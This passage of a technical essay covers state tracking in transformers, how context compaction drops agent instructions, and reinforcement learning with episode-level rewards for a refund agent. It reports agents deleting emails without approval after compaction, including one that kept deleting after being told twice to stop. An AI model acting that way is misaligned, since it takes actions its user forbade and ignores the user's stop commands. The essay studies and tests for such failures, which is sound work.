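The precision with which a transformer stores numbers affects what it can track in one pass over inputs of any length. In the paper's main model, a transformer with a fixed number of bits can solve exactly the r-trivial problems. With more precision inside the attention step, it can solve some but not all aperiodic problems. Even if the precision can grow with the logarithm of the input length, the transformer can't solve problems beyond the soluble tier, assuming that the circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, as most complexity theorists believe.

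The refund machine is in the easiest tier because it never returns to a state it has left. One layer of attention can check whether an event has occurred anywhere earlier, and the next layer can use the result, so a fixed number of layers can track the four stages through an episode of any length. Linear temporal logic, discussed in the previous section, expresses exactly the first two tiers, so goals written in it are never harder than aperiodic. The requirement that the account hold end as it began, which no such formula can express, is in the soluble tier.

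These limits apply to a single pass, but a model that reasons in writing makes many passes. If it writes down the automaton's state after each event, the next state depends only on the last written state and the next event, so finding it is a lookup in a finite table. In principle, the model can track any finite automaton this way, including those in the hardest tier. But it has to write one state per event, and one wrong state can make all the later ones wrong. If each update is right 99.9% of the time and errors are never corrected, a chain of 1,000 updates is right only about 37% of the time.

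*Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) found the expected benefit on short problems. GPT-4o and the larger Llama 3 model kept acceptable accuracy as the number of updates grew, particularly when they reasoned in writing, while the accuracy of smaller and older models dropped sharply after two updates. The paper attributes the benefit to models storing intermediate states in the context.

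### How well current models keep track

The newest measurements fit the theory fairly closely. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* includes StateBench, which has sequences of 8 to 64,000 updates from each tier. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash all did well on the r-trivial and aperiodic problems, but their accuracy on the soluble and general ones fell to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens of input.

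Training may not find a solution even when one exists. Transformers with 275 million parameters, trained on sequences of up to 256 updates, learned the r-trivial problems at those lengths but failed on longer sequences, in the best case after about ten times the training length. Pretrained models of up to 7 billion parameters did much better when the same updates were worded like a familiar benchmark than when they were worded like edits to spreadsheet cells.

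*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) directly compared state tracking with recall, which is finding a fact in the context. It tested 30 models on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. Some tasks were artificial, such as following balls under cups. Others resembled an agent's work, such as reading a long log of shell commands and giving the next command towards one of several parallel goals. At 512,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and the other commercial models were close to perfect on recall, but on the tasks involving cups, piles of coins and a simulated stock exchange, they were often no better than simple strategies such as guessing. As inputs grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, some models lost up to 80% of their performance on the benchmark, while recall hardly changed.

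Longer reasoning helped less than the theory suggests. When Yen and colleagues raised the limit on generated text from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, scores sometimes rose, but they levelled off between 16,000 and 32,000. Many models wrote out every update and reached the limit before finishing. One Qwen model was on swap 817 when its output ended.

Both benchmarks are harder than tracking a refund in a shop. Nearly every line in the cup game can change the answer, whereas three or four events in a refund conversation decide the status and the rest don't affect it. Yen and colleagues also told the models not to use code, which a real agent could use to count or replay the updates. For a goal like the refund, with an intact transcript, I expect a current model to identify the status correctly almost every time, and these results are no reason to add an automaton just for that.

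### How a summary can lose an instruction

But an agent that runs for hours produces more text than its context can hold. Context compaction replaces the older part of the transcript with a summary, which the model usually writes itself. A summary of Mei Davis's conversation might mention the water bottle and the order number but leave out that she hasn't yet agreed to the refund, or that the agent must ask her.

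*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) measured the effect with an agent that was cleaning up an inbox and had been told not to delete emails without approval. In 100 sessions, the agent made no unauthorised deletions before compaction. After a compaction at 100,000 tokens, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100. In 28 of those 30, the summary had omitted the instruction. When the user's next message repeated the instruction, the number fell to 13. Forgetting was therefore the main cause but not the only one, since the instruction was in the agent's context in those 13 sessions.

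The same paper introduced a wider set of tests called ConPACT. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the compaction methods tested there kept only 17% of the user's constraints on average. Extracting the constraints in a separate pass and pinning them, so that the summary could not change them, preserved most of them. On a set of programming tasks, replacing old tool results with placeholders let agents solve as many problems as summarising did, at lower cost. The paper infers that constraints get lost because a model rewrites the text, not because the text gets shorter.

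*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that forcing models with a million-token context to compact at between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens barely changed their benchmark scores, but that agents dropped more rules as the number of compactions grew. In real programming sessions, the summaries lost instructions about how to work and what to leave alone far more often than descriptions of what to build. An agent can often work out what it is building from the files in front of it, but an instruction such as "don't touch this folder" may appear only in the conversation. A shop that looks only at completed refunds could therefore miss that compaction is making its agent forget to ask for confirmation.

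Something like this seems to have happened to Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, in February 2026. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to wait for her approval before acting, but it deleted hundreds. In her account, quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost the instruction as a result. The same setup had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

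Yue's posts and screenshots document the deletion well, but the account of its cause rests on her own diagnosis. She also said she might have missed an instruction telling the agent to be proactive. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that she told the agent twice to stop before she killed the program at her computer. A lost instruction doesn't by itself explain why it carried on. LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* reports that the agent later wrote that it had remembered the rule and broken it, but a model's later explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence either way.

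### A memory test for the refund agent

A shop can test whether its own agent has this problem before it builds anything. The refund machine is useful even if the agent never sees it, because it supplies the right answer for every test transcript. To run the test, the shop holds the machine's state fixed and changes everything else.

1. Choose a state, such as u₂ (order read, customer not yet asked), and write a transcript that ends in it, in the format the agent really sees.
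2. Write a partner that ends with the same messages but in a different state. In one transcript the customer's "yes" answers a list of refund details, and in the other it answers an offer to check delivery times. Both continue with the same small talk and end with "Can you finish this now?" The agent should pay in the first and ask for confirmation in the second.
3. Put 10,000, 50,000 and 200,000 tokens of ordinary conversation between the decisive events and the end.
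4. Add distractors that resemble real events, such as a failed email lookup, or a customer who claims that a colleague has already checked his identity.
5. Run each transcript whole, after one compaction and after three, using the shop's real compaction method.

At the end, the tester asks the model to quote the decisive event, name the current status, and take its next action. Each request should go to a fresh copy of the conversation, because otherwise a status the model has just written down would be in its context when it chooses the action. Software can grade the action by comparing the tool call with what the machine allows. *Governance Decay* (2026), a study of compaction in seven models, similarly graded violations by searching each agent's final tool call for the forbidden effect, so its main measure needed no judge model.

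The first check that fails shows where to look:

| First failure | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The event is missing from the context | Compaction or truncation | Pin the event or status outside the summary |
| The model can't quote the event | Retrieval | Shorten the context or repeat the event near the end |
| It quotes the events but names the wrong status | Computation | Compute the status in code |
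| It names the right status but takes the wrong action | Not memory | Better training, or a block on the tool call |

An agent that makes no mistakes in 100 test runs could still have a true error rate of about 3%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 runs without a mistake. It makes sense to start with the longest transcripts the shop expects and try shorter ones only if the agent fails.

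### Writing the status into the context

A simple remedy is for software to keep a line of text at the end of the model's input, such as "Account authenticated. Order read. Customer has not confirmed the return," and update it after every step. The line is always recent, so the model doesn't have to search for it, and the software can reinsert it after each compaction. The model also doesn't have to work out its progress from the history. In Ni and colleagues' terms, the progress-tracking part of the task now has a memory length of 1.

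The shop should run its test transcripts in three versions: with the transcript alone, with a progress note that the agent keeps itself, and with the line written by software. The agent's own note needs no engineering, but it depends on the model detecting each event, and a summary can garble it. The software needs a labelling function, but for the refund, three yes/no flags work as well as an automaton. An automaton is worth building when the status depends on many interacting updates.

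None of the results above tests such a line directly. The closest evidence is about rules. Pinning rules preserved most of them, and repeating one rule cut the sessions with unauthorised deletions from 30 to 13 in 100. That is a large improvement for one sentence, but a shop could not accept 13 bad sessions in 100, so a reminder can't replace a check on the refund call itself.

The software should overwrite the old line instead of adding a new one below it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes tests in which facts changed over time. Memory stores that only added entries did worse than no memory at all, while stores that withdrew contradicted entries stayed accurate. A wrong line may also do more harm than no line, because the model may trust it over the transcript. The shop can measure this by planting a false "customer has confirmed" line in some test runs and counting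 how often the agent pays.

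## Testing whether an episode-level reward can teach the behaviour

An agent can have all the information it needs in its context and still pay refunds without asking, because it never learned that asking matters. Similarly, in the T-Maze experiments, a transformer that could remember a sign for 1,500 steps still failed to learn a detour whose reward came 250 steps later. The argument against reward machines is that a language model can learn such behaviour from one score at the end of each episode. Whether this works depends largely on how often the agent already succeeds, which a shop can measure before training.

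### How GRPO turns scores into credit

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces GRPO to DeepSeekMath, a model for mathematics from the Chinese company DeepSeek. PPO, the older method it adapts, trains an extra network to predict how well an attempt will turn out, and credits an action for doing better than predicted. GRPO drops that network and compares attempts with one another. The model attempts the same task n times, the attempts earn rewards r₁, …, rₙ, and attempt i gets the advantage

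Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ).

Suppose the agent attempts Mei Davis's return eight times and the refund machine gives three attempts a 1 and five a 0. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each success has an advantage of +1.29 and each failure has an advantage of −0.77. Training then raises the probability of everything the model wrote in the successful attempts and lowers it for the failed ones, in proportion to these advantages.

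When an episode gets a single score, every token the model generated in it gets the same advantage (*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, 2025). If a failed attempt authenticated the customer, read the order, got the customer's confirmation and then refunded the wrong card, the correct authentication gets −0.77, the same advantage as the wrong refund. The credit assignment survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) gives a similar example, in which one wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

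These errors partly cancel over many attempts. An attempt that skips authentication never receives a 1 from the refund machine, so authentication occurs in every success but only in some failures. On average, the probability of authentication therefore rises. The open question is how many attempts it takes for this increase to exceed the noise.

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0. The reward then has no effect on the weights, although the penalty GRPO usually includes for moving away from the original model can still change them. The refund machine gives a reward of 0 both to an attempt that fails only at the last step and to one that breaks a rule immediately, so GRPO treats them alike.

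The choice of score therefore determines which groups the model can learn from. If all eight attempts produce the right final database but three skipped authentication, τ-bench gives every attempt a 1 and the model learns nothing from the group. The refund machine gives those three a 0, so training on the same group favours authentication.

### Six subtasks, or twelve

Suppose a request has six subtasks, the agent passes each with probability 0.7, and the score is 1 only if it passes all six. The agent succeeds in 0.7⁶, or 11.8%, of attempts. A group of eight attempts contains no success with probability (1 − 0.118)⁸, or 37%. With twelve subtasks, the agent succeeds in 1.4% of attempts, and 89% of groups contain no success.

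The calculation assumes that subtasks are independent, so passing one doesn't change the chance of passing the next. If one misunderstanding of the shop's policy causes several failures at once, the agent passes every subtask more than 11.8% of the time, and would do so 70% of the time if the subtasks were perfectly correlated. The 11.8% figure is correct even without independence if 0.7 is the chance of passing each subtask given that the agent passed all the earlier ones.

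The calculation also assumes that every task has the same success rate. If the agent instead always succeeded on 11.8% of tasks and never on the others, the average would be the same, but no group would contain both a success and a failure. The average success rate can therefore look adequate even when the rewards would provide almost no learning signal.

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, give the general formula. If attempts at a task succeed independently with probability p, a group of n is mixed with probability

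1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Success rate on the task | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 32 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% (twelve subtasks) | 11% | 20% | 36% | 59% |
| 5% | 34% | 56% | 81% | 96% |
| 11.8% (six subtasks) | 63% | 87% | 98% | over 99% |
| 99% | 8% | 15% | 28% | 47% |

The six-subtask request needs groups of about 13 for 80% of them to be mixed, and the twelve-subtask request needs groups of about 116. Each further subtask multiplies the required size by roughly 1.4. The bottom row shows that the signal also fades once the agent has nearly mastered a task.

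Rare successes also give a noisy training signal. When one attempt in a group of n succeeds, its advantage is √(n − 1) and each failure's is −1/√(n − 1). In a group of eight, these are about 2.6 and −0.4. If the successful attempt included an unnecessary lookup, training reinforces that lookup as strongly as the steps that led to the success.

These figures change quickly as the model improves. If the agent passes each subtask with probability 0.95 instead of 0.7, it passes all twelve in 54% of attempts, and 99% of groups of eight attempts contain both passes and failures. A request that is nearly untrainable for one model can therefore be straightforward for its successor, without anyone having to design an intermediate reward.

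Another way to get mixed groups is to give partial credit by scoring each episode as the fraction of the six subtasks passed, since hardly any group of eight will then have all its scores equal. This is still an episode-level reward and needs no automaton, but it changes the goal, as partial credit in a checklist does.

### What the theory says about one score per episode

Theorists have asked how much harder learning becomes when the learner sees only a total. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that explores for itself and gets one score between 0 and 1 per episode. Their algorithm comes within ε of the best policy after a number of episodes of order

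C_cov H³ / ε²,

where H is the number of steps. (They leave out logarithmic terms and a factor for the range of value and reward functions the learner considers.) The comparable bound with a reward at every step is smaller by a factor of about H. For a 30-step task, that suggests up to thirty times as many episodes, which is expensive but not hopeless.

Everything then depends on C_cov, the coverability coefficient, which Chen and colleagues take from *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022). It measures how widely the situations that different policies reach can vary. For a given step, let d_π(s, a) be the probability that policy π is in state s and takes action a. Let μ be a fixed distribution over such pairs, which one can think of as a standard mix of experience. Then

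C_cov = min over μ of the max over π, s and a of d_π(s, a) / μ(s, a),

taken at the step where this is largest. A low value means that one mix of experience contains a fair amount of whatever any policy might do.

There is a simpler way to compute it. If d_π(s, a) ≤ C μ(s, a) for every policy and pair, adding up over all pairs gives Σ max_π d_π(s, a) ≤ C, because μ sums to 1. Choosing μ in proportion to max_π d_π(s, a) achieves this limit. So at each step the coefficient is the sum, over all pairs, of the highest probability with which any policy can reach that pair. This shows what difference an automaton makes:

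1. Let the state be the environment's state plus the machine's state. There are at most |S||U||A| pairs and no term in the sum exceeds 1, so C_cov ≤ |S||U||A|.
2. Let the state be the whole transcript, with |A| actions available at each step and tools that respond predictably. After H steps there are |A|ᴴ action sequences, each with its own transcript. For each sequence, some policy follows it with certainty, so every term is 1 and C_cov = |A|ᴴ.

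With only two actions and 30 steps, there are more than a billion possible transcripts. With the refund machine's four progress states, an environment with 100 states and ten actions has at most 4,000 combinations of environment state, progress state and action.

This is the best theoretical argument for using an automaton in training, but it has limits. A refund conversation has far more than 100 states, because the customer can write anything. The automaton summarises only the part of the history that matters to the goal, and someone would have to compress the rest as well. The bound for per-step rewards also contains C_cov, so the argument supports a compact state but provides little evidence for or against intermediate rewards. And when the upper bound is huge, the theorem gives no useful guarantee, but learning may still succeed.

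A pretrained model can avoid the worst case because C_cov takes its maximum over the policies under consideration, and these need not include ones that produce gibberish. Suppose we consider only policies that make no transcript more than C times as likely as the pretrained model π₀ does. Taking μ to be π₀'s own distribution over transcripts then shows that C_cov is at most C, however many transcripts are possible.

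C must be large enough for this set to include a good policy. Suppose success depends only on what the agent does. One good policy then produces only π₀'s successful transcripts, in their original proportions. If π₀ succeeds with probability p, this policy makes each successful transcript 1/p times as likely, so C = 1/p is enough. If π₀ never succeeds, no finite C is enough. The value of 1/p is 8.5 for the six-subtask request and 72 for the twelve-subtask one, compared with billions for an untrained agent.

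#### Learning from recorded episodes

A shop may already have thousands of logged conversations, each with a final score. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) shows that such a log can be nearly as useful as one with a reward at every step. The method fits per-step rewards so that their totals match the recorded scores as closely as possible, adds them to the log, and then applies any standard algorithm for learning from logs. The extra error grows only polynomially with the episode length H.

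It is surprising that this works, because errors in individual rewards could cancel in the total and go unnoticed. Jia and colleagues' proof relies on different episodes passing through the same state. If the rewards leading up to a shared state could have large errors, errors in the later rewards would not always cancel them, and some totals would be wrong.

When each transcript is its own state, episodes never share a state in this way. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss DPO, a method that trains language models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When the model appends each token to its context, covering individual steps means covering whole transcripts, which can be exponentially harder. Their reassuring theorem is therefore weakest for an agent that reads its full history, unless the agent that generated the logs already produced good transcripts fairly often.

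Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, show that learning from logs that record only total rewards takes on the order of H⁴/ε² episodes in the worst case, when each step earns at most one point. The known lower bound with per-step rewards is H³/ε². Their totals run up to H, so these powers are not comparable with those of Chen and colleagues. Their hard example has one state per step, two actions and no randomness in the transitions, so the extra factor of H can only come from combining H rewards into one number.

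#### When the score is not a sum

These results assume that the expected score is a sum of rewards, each depending on one state and one action. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020) show in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* that each finished episode then gives a linear equation in the unknown rewards, and that the learner can solve for them with enough episodes.

The reward for a valid refund is such a sum when the state includes the machine's state or the whole transcript, but not when the state is just the database and the latest message. In the first case, every term is 0 except the final reward.

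Ren and Xie also studied how to learn the right choice at each stage from a score that is 1 only if every stage succeeds. If each of H stages has one right and one wrong choice, and the logged attempts consist of random choices, nearly every attempt scores 0 and reveals almost nothing. A learner then needs at least 2ᴴ⁻² attempts to get within 1/8 of the best result, which is about 1,000 for 12 stages and 270 million for 30.

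This is the earlier subtask example with 0.5 instead of 0.7. Adding the machine's state to the log wouldn't help much on its own, because few random attempts get far enough to show what works at a late stage. A log of which individual stages passed would help a lot, because about half the attempts would contain the right choice at any given stage. A labelling function can produce such a log if software can recognise each stage.

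Even short episodes can be hard to learn from when the agent sees only the total reward. Chen and colleagues construct a two-step problem whose rewards depend on d unknown numbers. With a reward after each step, about d²/ε² episodes are enough. With only the total, any algorithm needs a number of episodes exponential in d, even when it is given the exact rules for how actions change the state. The problem is then as hard as searching for a small region of good choices when every choice outside it gets the same score.

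None of these guarantees covers GRPO. The main algorithm of Chen and colleagues deliberately tries policies that might turn out to be good, but choosing them requires an optimisation that they describe as computationally inefficient. GRPO is a policy-gradient method, so it reinforces behaviour that earned reward. Efroni and colleagues note that such methods can need exponentially many episodes when success is hard to find by exploring. It is therefore important to check how often a language-model agent succeeds before training, and experiments are needed to find out whether GRPO is good enough.

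### Agents trained on the outcome alone

AppWorld is a benchmark of everyday chores across nine simulated apps, in which an agent writes and runs Python code over dozens of turns. Hidden unit tests check the final state of the apps. LOOP was one of the first methods used to train agents on AppWorld. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes LOOP as comparing each attempt's score, the fraction of tests passed, with the average score of the other attempts in its group. In the results that Pu and colleagues collected, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with LOOP completed 72.6% of the normal test tasks and 47.2% of the harder set, which includes apps absent from training.

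LOOP excluded the hardest training tasks because they seemed to do harm. Pu and colleagues think LOOP made too few attempts at each of those tasks. They trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on all 90 training tasks, with 32 attempts per task in each round. An attempt scored 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. They used no example solutions or intermediate rewards. Training ran for 90 rounds, or about 259,000 episodes of up to 50 turns each.

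They applied the same approach to software repair with Qwen3.5-9B, using groups of 16 and up to 80 turns. There the score was 1 for a patch that passed the project's tests, 0 for one that failed them, and −0.2 if the agent produced nothing to test. The success rates below, in per cent, are averages over four runs:

| Test | Untrained | Untrained, higher limits | Trained | Trained, higher limits |
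|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, normal | 22.8 | 32.4 | 79.5 | 83.2 |
| AppWorld, harder set | – | 19.7 | 54.6 | 66.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 31.3 | – | 47.9 | 50.2 |

"Higher limits" means the agent could use more context and take more turns when tested, up to 100 on AppWorld. These are large gains from a single reward per episode. The untrained model solved 58.9% of the normal AppWorld tasks at least once in four tries, so training did more than make occasional successes reliable. However, four tries are too few to show everything the untrained model could do.

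The training logs fit the calculation about mixed groups. Groups with no success disappeared within about ten rounds. Later, most groups contained only successes, and the hardest tasks supplied most of the remaining signal. The model began with a success rate above 20% on the normal test tasks, so we can't infer from these results what happens to an agent that starts near zero.

Pu and colleagues then changed one setting at a time and retrained:

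| Change | Effect on AppWorld score (points) |
|---|---|
| Update twice on each batch of attempts instead of once | −17.4 |
| Groups of 8 instead of 32 | −16.4 |
| No penalty for moving away from the original model | −7.0 |
| Leave out the hardest tasks | −6.0 |
| Give long and short episodes equal total weight | −5.4 |
| Score the fraction of tests passed | −1.8 |

The smaller groups also meant a quarter as many episodes, so the second row doesn't separate the effects of group size and the amount of data. Each row is a single run, and a difference of 1.8 points could easily be due to chance. The results suggest that partial credit was unnecessary here, but they don't show that it does harm.

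Comparisons with other methods are weaker evidence. LOOP used a larger but older model. ESAT, which trains a model to imitate generated examples, used the same Qwen3-14B and averaged 75.2% on the normal tasks over eight runs. Pu and colleagues compare this average with their single leaderboard run of 86.9% and report a lead of nearly 12 points. The lead falls to 8 points if their four-run average of 83.2% is used instead.

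A shop may also not need to train a small model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, no longer a recent model, reached 83.9% on the same tasks in a simple loop with no extra training.

*Search More, Think Less* (2026) uses the same kind of reward for agents that search the web over many steps. A judge model gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training leaves out attempts that failed because of a server error, and some that ran too long. Pu and colleagues also discard attempts that the test system broke, but they give 0 to an agent that gets stuck in a loop. A shop also has to separate system failures from the agent's own mistakes, because if the payment service goes down after a flawless conversation, a score of 0 makes the agent less likely to repeat what it did right.

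#### Does the signal fade as episodes get longer?

Two surveys are more pessimistic about episode-level rewards. Zhang says agent episodes run from 10 to more than 100 turns, often with hundreds of thousands of tokens, and argues that a single score for the whole episode becomes less informative as episodes grow to that length. *The Horizon Gap* finds the same pattern across the papers it covers and reports that researchers respond by creating denser signals.

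Denser signals are popular, but that doesn't show they were necessary. Many of the methods that use them were trained with groups of eight or fewer, for which the outcome signal is weakest. The experiments by Pu and colleagues test more directly whether denser signals are needed, but they cover only two kinds of task, small open models and at most 80 turns in training. There is no good evidence either way for agents that work for hours.

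In the subtask example, if the agent passes each of six subtasks 70% of the time, about one in six attempts that authenticate the customer goes on to succeed. With twelve subtasks, about one in fifty does, and the episode-level reward counts against authentication in the other 49. Adding subtasks does less harm when the agent is more reliable at each one. If it passes each subtask 95% of the time, more than half of the attempts that authenticate the customer still succeed with twelve.

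#### Final states and rules about order

Like τ-bench's database check, the AppWorld tests would miss an agent that read private data before it was allowed to. Weak tests can also reward poor work. *The Horizon Gap* reports findings that a substantial share of SWE-bench successes came from weak test suites or leaked training data. Pu and colleagues removed every repository in the test set from their training data, which addresses one route for leaks but not weak tests. Their results show that one score can teach an agent to reach a final state over dozens of turns, but not that it can teach the agent to ask first. The closest evidence for that is the checklist training described earlier, where one reward per episode covered conduct during the conversation and kept improving the model.

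However, an agent starts with a lower success rate when the score also checks conduct. Suppose an agent produces the right database in 60% of attempts and asks for confirmation in 90% of those. The refund machine then gives a reward of 1 in 54% of attempts, which is enough for GRPO to learn from. But if the agent never asks for confirmation, the reward is always 0 and GRPO has no successful attempts to reinforce. Adding "list the details and wait for a yes" to the instructions may be enough to produce the first successes.

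### A pilot run before training

A team can find out which of these situations it is in by running a pilot, without updating the model. A pilot of 100 tasks with 32 attempts each takes 3,200 episodes, only slightly more than Pu and colleagues used in each training round.

1. Choose tasks in the proportions the shop expects, including difficult ones, and run the agent with its real instructions, tools and limits.
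2. Score every attempt with the exact program that training will use, and set aside attempts that failed because of an outage.
3. Count the successes on each task separately. If k of 32 attempts succeeded, a random group of eight from them is mixed with probability 1 − [C(k, 8) + C(32 − k, 8)] / C(32, 8), where C(m, 8) is the number of ways to choose 8 from m. With two successes, that is 44%.
4. Record the number of turns and tokens in each attempt, and how many attempts ran into a limit.
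5. Run the refund machine over the failed attempts and note the state each was in when it stopped or broke a rule.

The average over tasks from step 3 predicts the share of useful groups at the start of training. The shop can repeat the calculation for groups of 16 before deciding what to pay for.

| Pilot result | What to do first |
|---|---|
| Most groups would be mixed | Train on the episode-level score alone |
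| Most tasks have one or two successes in 32 | Use larger groups, and add easier tasks |
| Most tasks have no success | Improve the instructions, train on good examples, or reward intermediate steps |
| Nearly every attempt succeeds | Check that the score detects broken rules before training at all |

A task with no successes in 32 attempts could still have a true success rate as high as about 9%, at 95% confidence, so it's worth running more attempts on a few such tasks before giving up on the episode-level reward.

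Episode length affects both cost and fairness, since an attempt that hits the turn limit scores 0 even if it was going well. Pu and colleagues set their training limits high enough to cover the successful attempts at hard tasks in their pilot, and raised the limits only for testing. If many of the shop's failures are unfinished conversations, a higher limit may raise the success rate more cheaply than any change to the reward.

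The states from step 5 show where the agent goes wrong. If it fails mostly by breaking a rule in u₂, it is paying without asking, and the shop can check whether it ever asks. If failures are spread evenly over the four states, no single instruction will fix them.

Finally, the shop should compare the average scores of attempts that asked for confirmation and attempts that didn't. If the score checks only the final database, the two averages may be almost equal, and then training won't teach the agent to ask, however many groups are mixed.

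## Giving credit within the episode, with and without an automaton

If nearly every attempt in a pilot fails, or long attempts fail because of one late mistake, a team may want a training signal that separates good steps from bad ones within an episode. Reward machines provided this signal well for the agents of 2018 by letting them reuse one experience for every stage of a task and by making it possible to reward progress. Reusing experience works poorly for an agent that reads its own transcript. Rewarding progress still works, but a version that is guaranteed to leave the goal unchanged adds nothing to GRPO's whole-episode comparison.

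### One experience, reused for every automaton state

The original method for reward machines, QRM, keeps a separate set of Q-learning value estimates for each machine state, so an office agent has one set for fetching coffee and another for delivering it. Toro Icarte and colleagues later proposed a simpler version, CRM (counterfactual experiences for reward machines), which keeps one set of estimates and adds the machine's state as an input. When the estimates fit in a table, the two methods make identical updates.

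Both methods learn from each step as if it had happened in every state of the machine. If the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in s′, CRM computes the following experience for every machine state ū:

⟨s, ū, a, δᵣ(ū, L(s, a, s′)), s′, δᵤ(ū, L(s, a, s′))⟩.

Suppose a simple refund agent pays the right account immediately after authenticating the customer. The machine is in u₁, so the agent breaks a rule and earns 0. CRM also records that the same payment in u₃ would have completed the task and earned 1. The agent learns how to finish the task before it has obtained a confirmation.

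CRM did better than ordinary learning with the machine's state in all the main gridworld experiments, and the gap was largest in a Minecraft-like world where rewards were rarest. CRM required one update per machine state at every step. It helped much less in a task where a simulated runner had to pass a chain of points and was rewarded only at the last one, because imagining the runner at another stage rarely produced a reward.

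The method relies on the environment behaving the same way whatever state the machine is in. An office agent that walks north reaches the same square with or without coffee. For a language-model agent, the state is the transcript, and the transcript determines the machine's state. If we change u₁ to u₃ but keep a transcript in which nobody read the order or agreed to anything, we get a situation that can't occur.

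A shop that writes a status line into the context could change only that line, but this would train the model to pay whenever the line reads "confirmed", even when the conversation shows otherwise. A consistent example would also need the missing turns, and because the customer might respond differently after them, producing it would mean running a new episode.

CRM also doesn't fit GRPO, because it needs an off-policy learner, which can learn from actions that a different policy chose, while GRPO compares attempts that the current model has just made. CRM is less useful for a pretrained model in any case, since the same weights already handle a refund call at every stage. The idea of a separate expectation for each machine state still applies.

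### Progress payments that cancel out

Potential-based shaping adds rewards for progress without changing which policies are best. The designer gives each machine state u a number Φ(u), its potential, and adds to every step the amount

γΦ(u′) − Φ(u),

where u′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1.

To see why the goal survives, add up the discounted payments over an episode of T steps. Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is

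γᵀΦ(u_T) − Φ(u₀).

If every final state has potential 0, only −Φ(u₀) is left. Every attempt starts in u₀, so shaping changes every attempt's return by the same constant. *StraTA* (2026), a training method for language agents, sets γ = 1 because the environment usually gives only a final reward. With that setting, the shaped total is the original score minus Φ(u₀). GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes the constant and leaves the same advantages as without shaping.

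In the refund machine, let the potentials of u₀, u₁, u₂ and u₃ be 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and let both endings have potential 0.

| Attempt | Reward at each change of state, with shaping | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Valid refund | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1 |
| Authenticates, reads the order, pays without asking | 0.25, 0.25, −0.5 | 0 |
| Reads the order before authenticating | 0 | 0 |
| Obtains a yes, then runs out of turns | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, −0.75 | 0 |

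In the last row, the trainer has to treat running out of turns as the end of the episode and subtract the 0.75. All three failures then total 0, however far the agent got, so a group of only such failures gives GRPO no learning signal.

#### Potentials as a baseline

Shaping does make a difference if the algorithm scores each turn by the reward from that turn onwards. Let Gₜ be the original reward from turn t to the end. With γ = 1, the shaped version is

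G′ₜ = Gₜ − Φ(uₜ).

The potential now acts as a baseline, a number to compare the result with. It doesn't depend on the action taken at turn t, so it leaves the average direction of training unchanged, but it can reduce the noise.

Suppose 37.5% of all attempts succeed, 90% of those that reach u₃ succeed, and Φ equals these success rates. If an attempt obtains a confirmation and then refunds the wrong card, its authentication turn scores −0.375 and its payment turn scores −0.9. GRPO would give both turns the same penalty. With the baseline, the payment gets a larger penalty than the authentication, although the authentication is still penalized despite being correct.

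When every attempt fails, Gₜ is 0 at every turn, and each turn in u₂ gets −Φ(u₂) whatever the agent did. The baseline therefore can't show which action in u₂ was better.

#### A potential the machine can calculate for itself

Toro Icarte and colleagues compute potentials automatically. They treat the machine as a small decision problem in which the agent can choose any event. They then calculate the best discounted reward v*(u) from each state and set Φ(u) = −v*(u). In the coffee task with γ = 0.9, the agent gets 0.09 for each step without coffee and 0.1 for each step with it, so having coffee is slightly better.

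Because good and bad endings must have the same potential, the agent also gets a shaping reward of 0.9 or 1.0 for breaking a decoration. This doesn't change the best policy, because the agent would get the same shaping reward for finishing properly, plus the real reward. In the experiments, shaping helped Q-learning and CRM in gridworlds but not in worlds with continuous positions and speeds.

The automatic method is of little use at γ = 1. In the refund machine, every progress state can still lead to a reward of 1, so v*(u) is 1 for all of them and moving between them earns nothing. A shop would have to choose the potentials by hand or estimate them from earlier attempts.

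### Getting a signal from a group of failures

A group in which every attempt fails can still provide a signal if the algorithm scores each turn only by what happens next. With the potentials in the table, authentication gets +0.25, reading the order gets +0.25 and paying without asking gets −0.5, even though the rewards for the attempt sum to 0. If Φ(u) were the true chance of success from u, and nothing else in the transcript affected that chance, these one-step rewards would on average equal each action's true advantage.

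The potentials have to come from outside the failed group. If the shop estimates them from eight attempts that all failed, every estimate is 0 and the signal disappears again.

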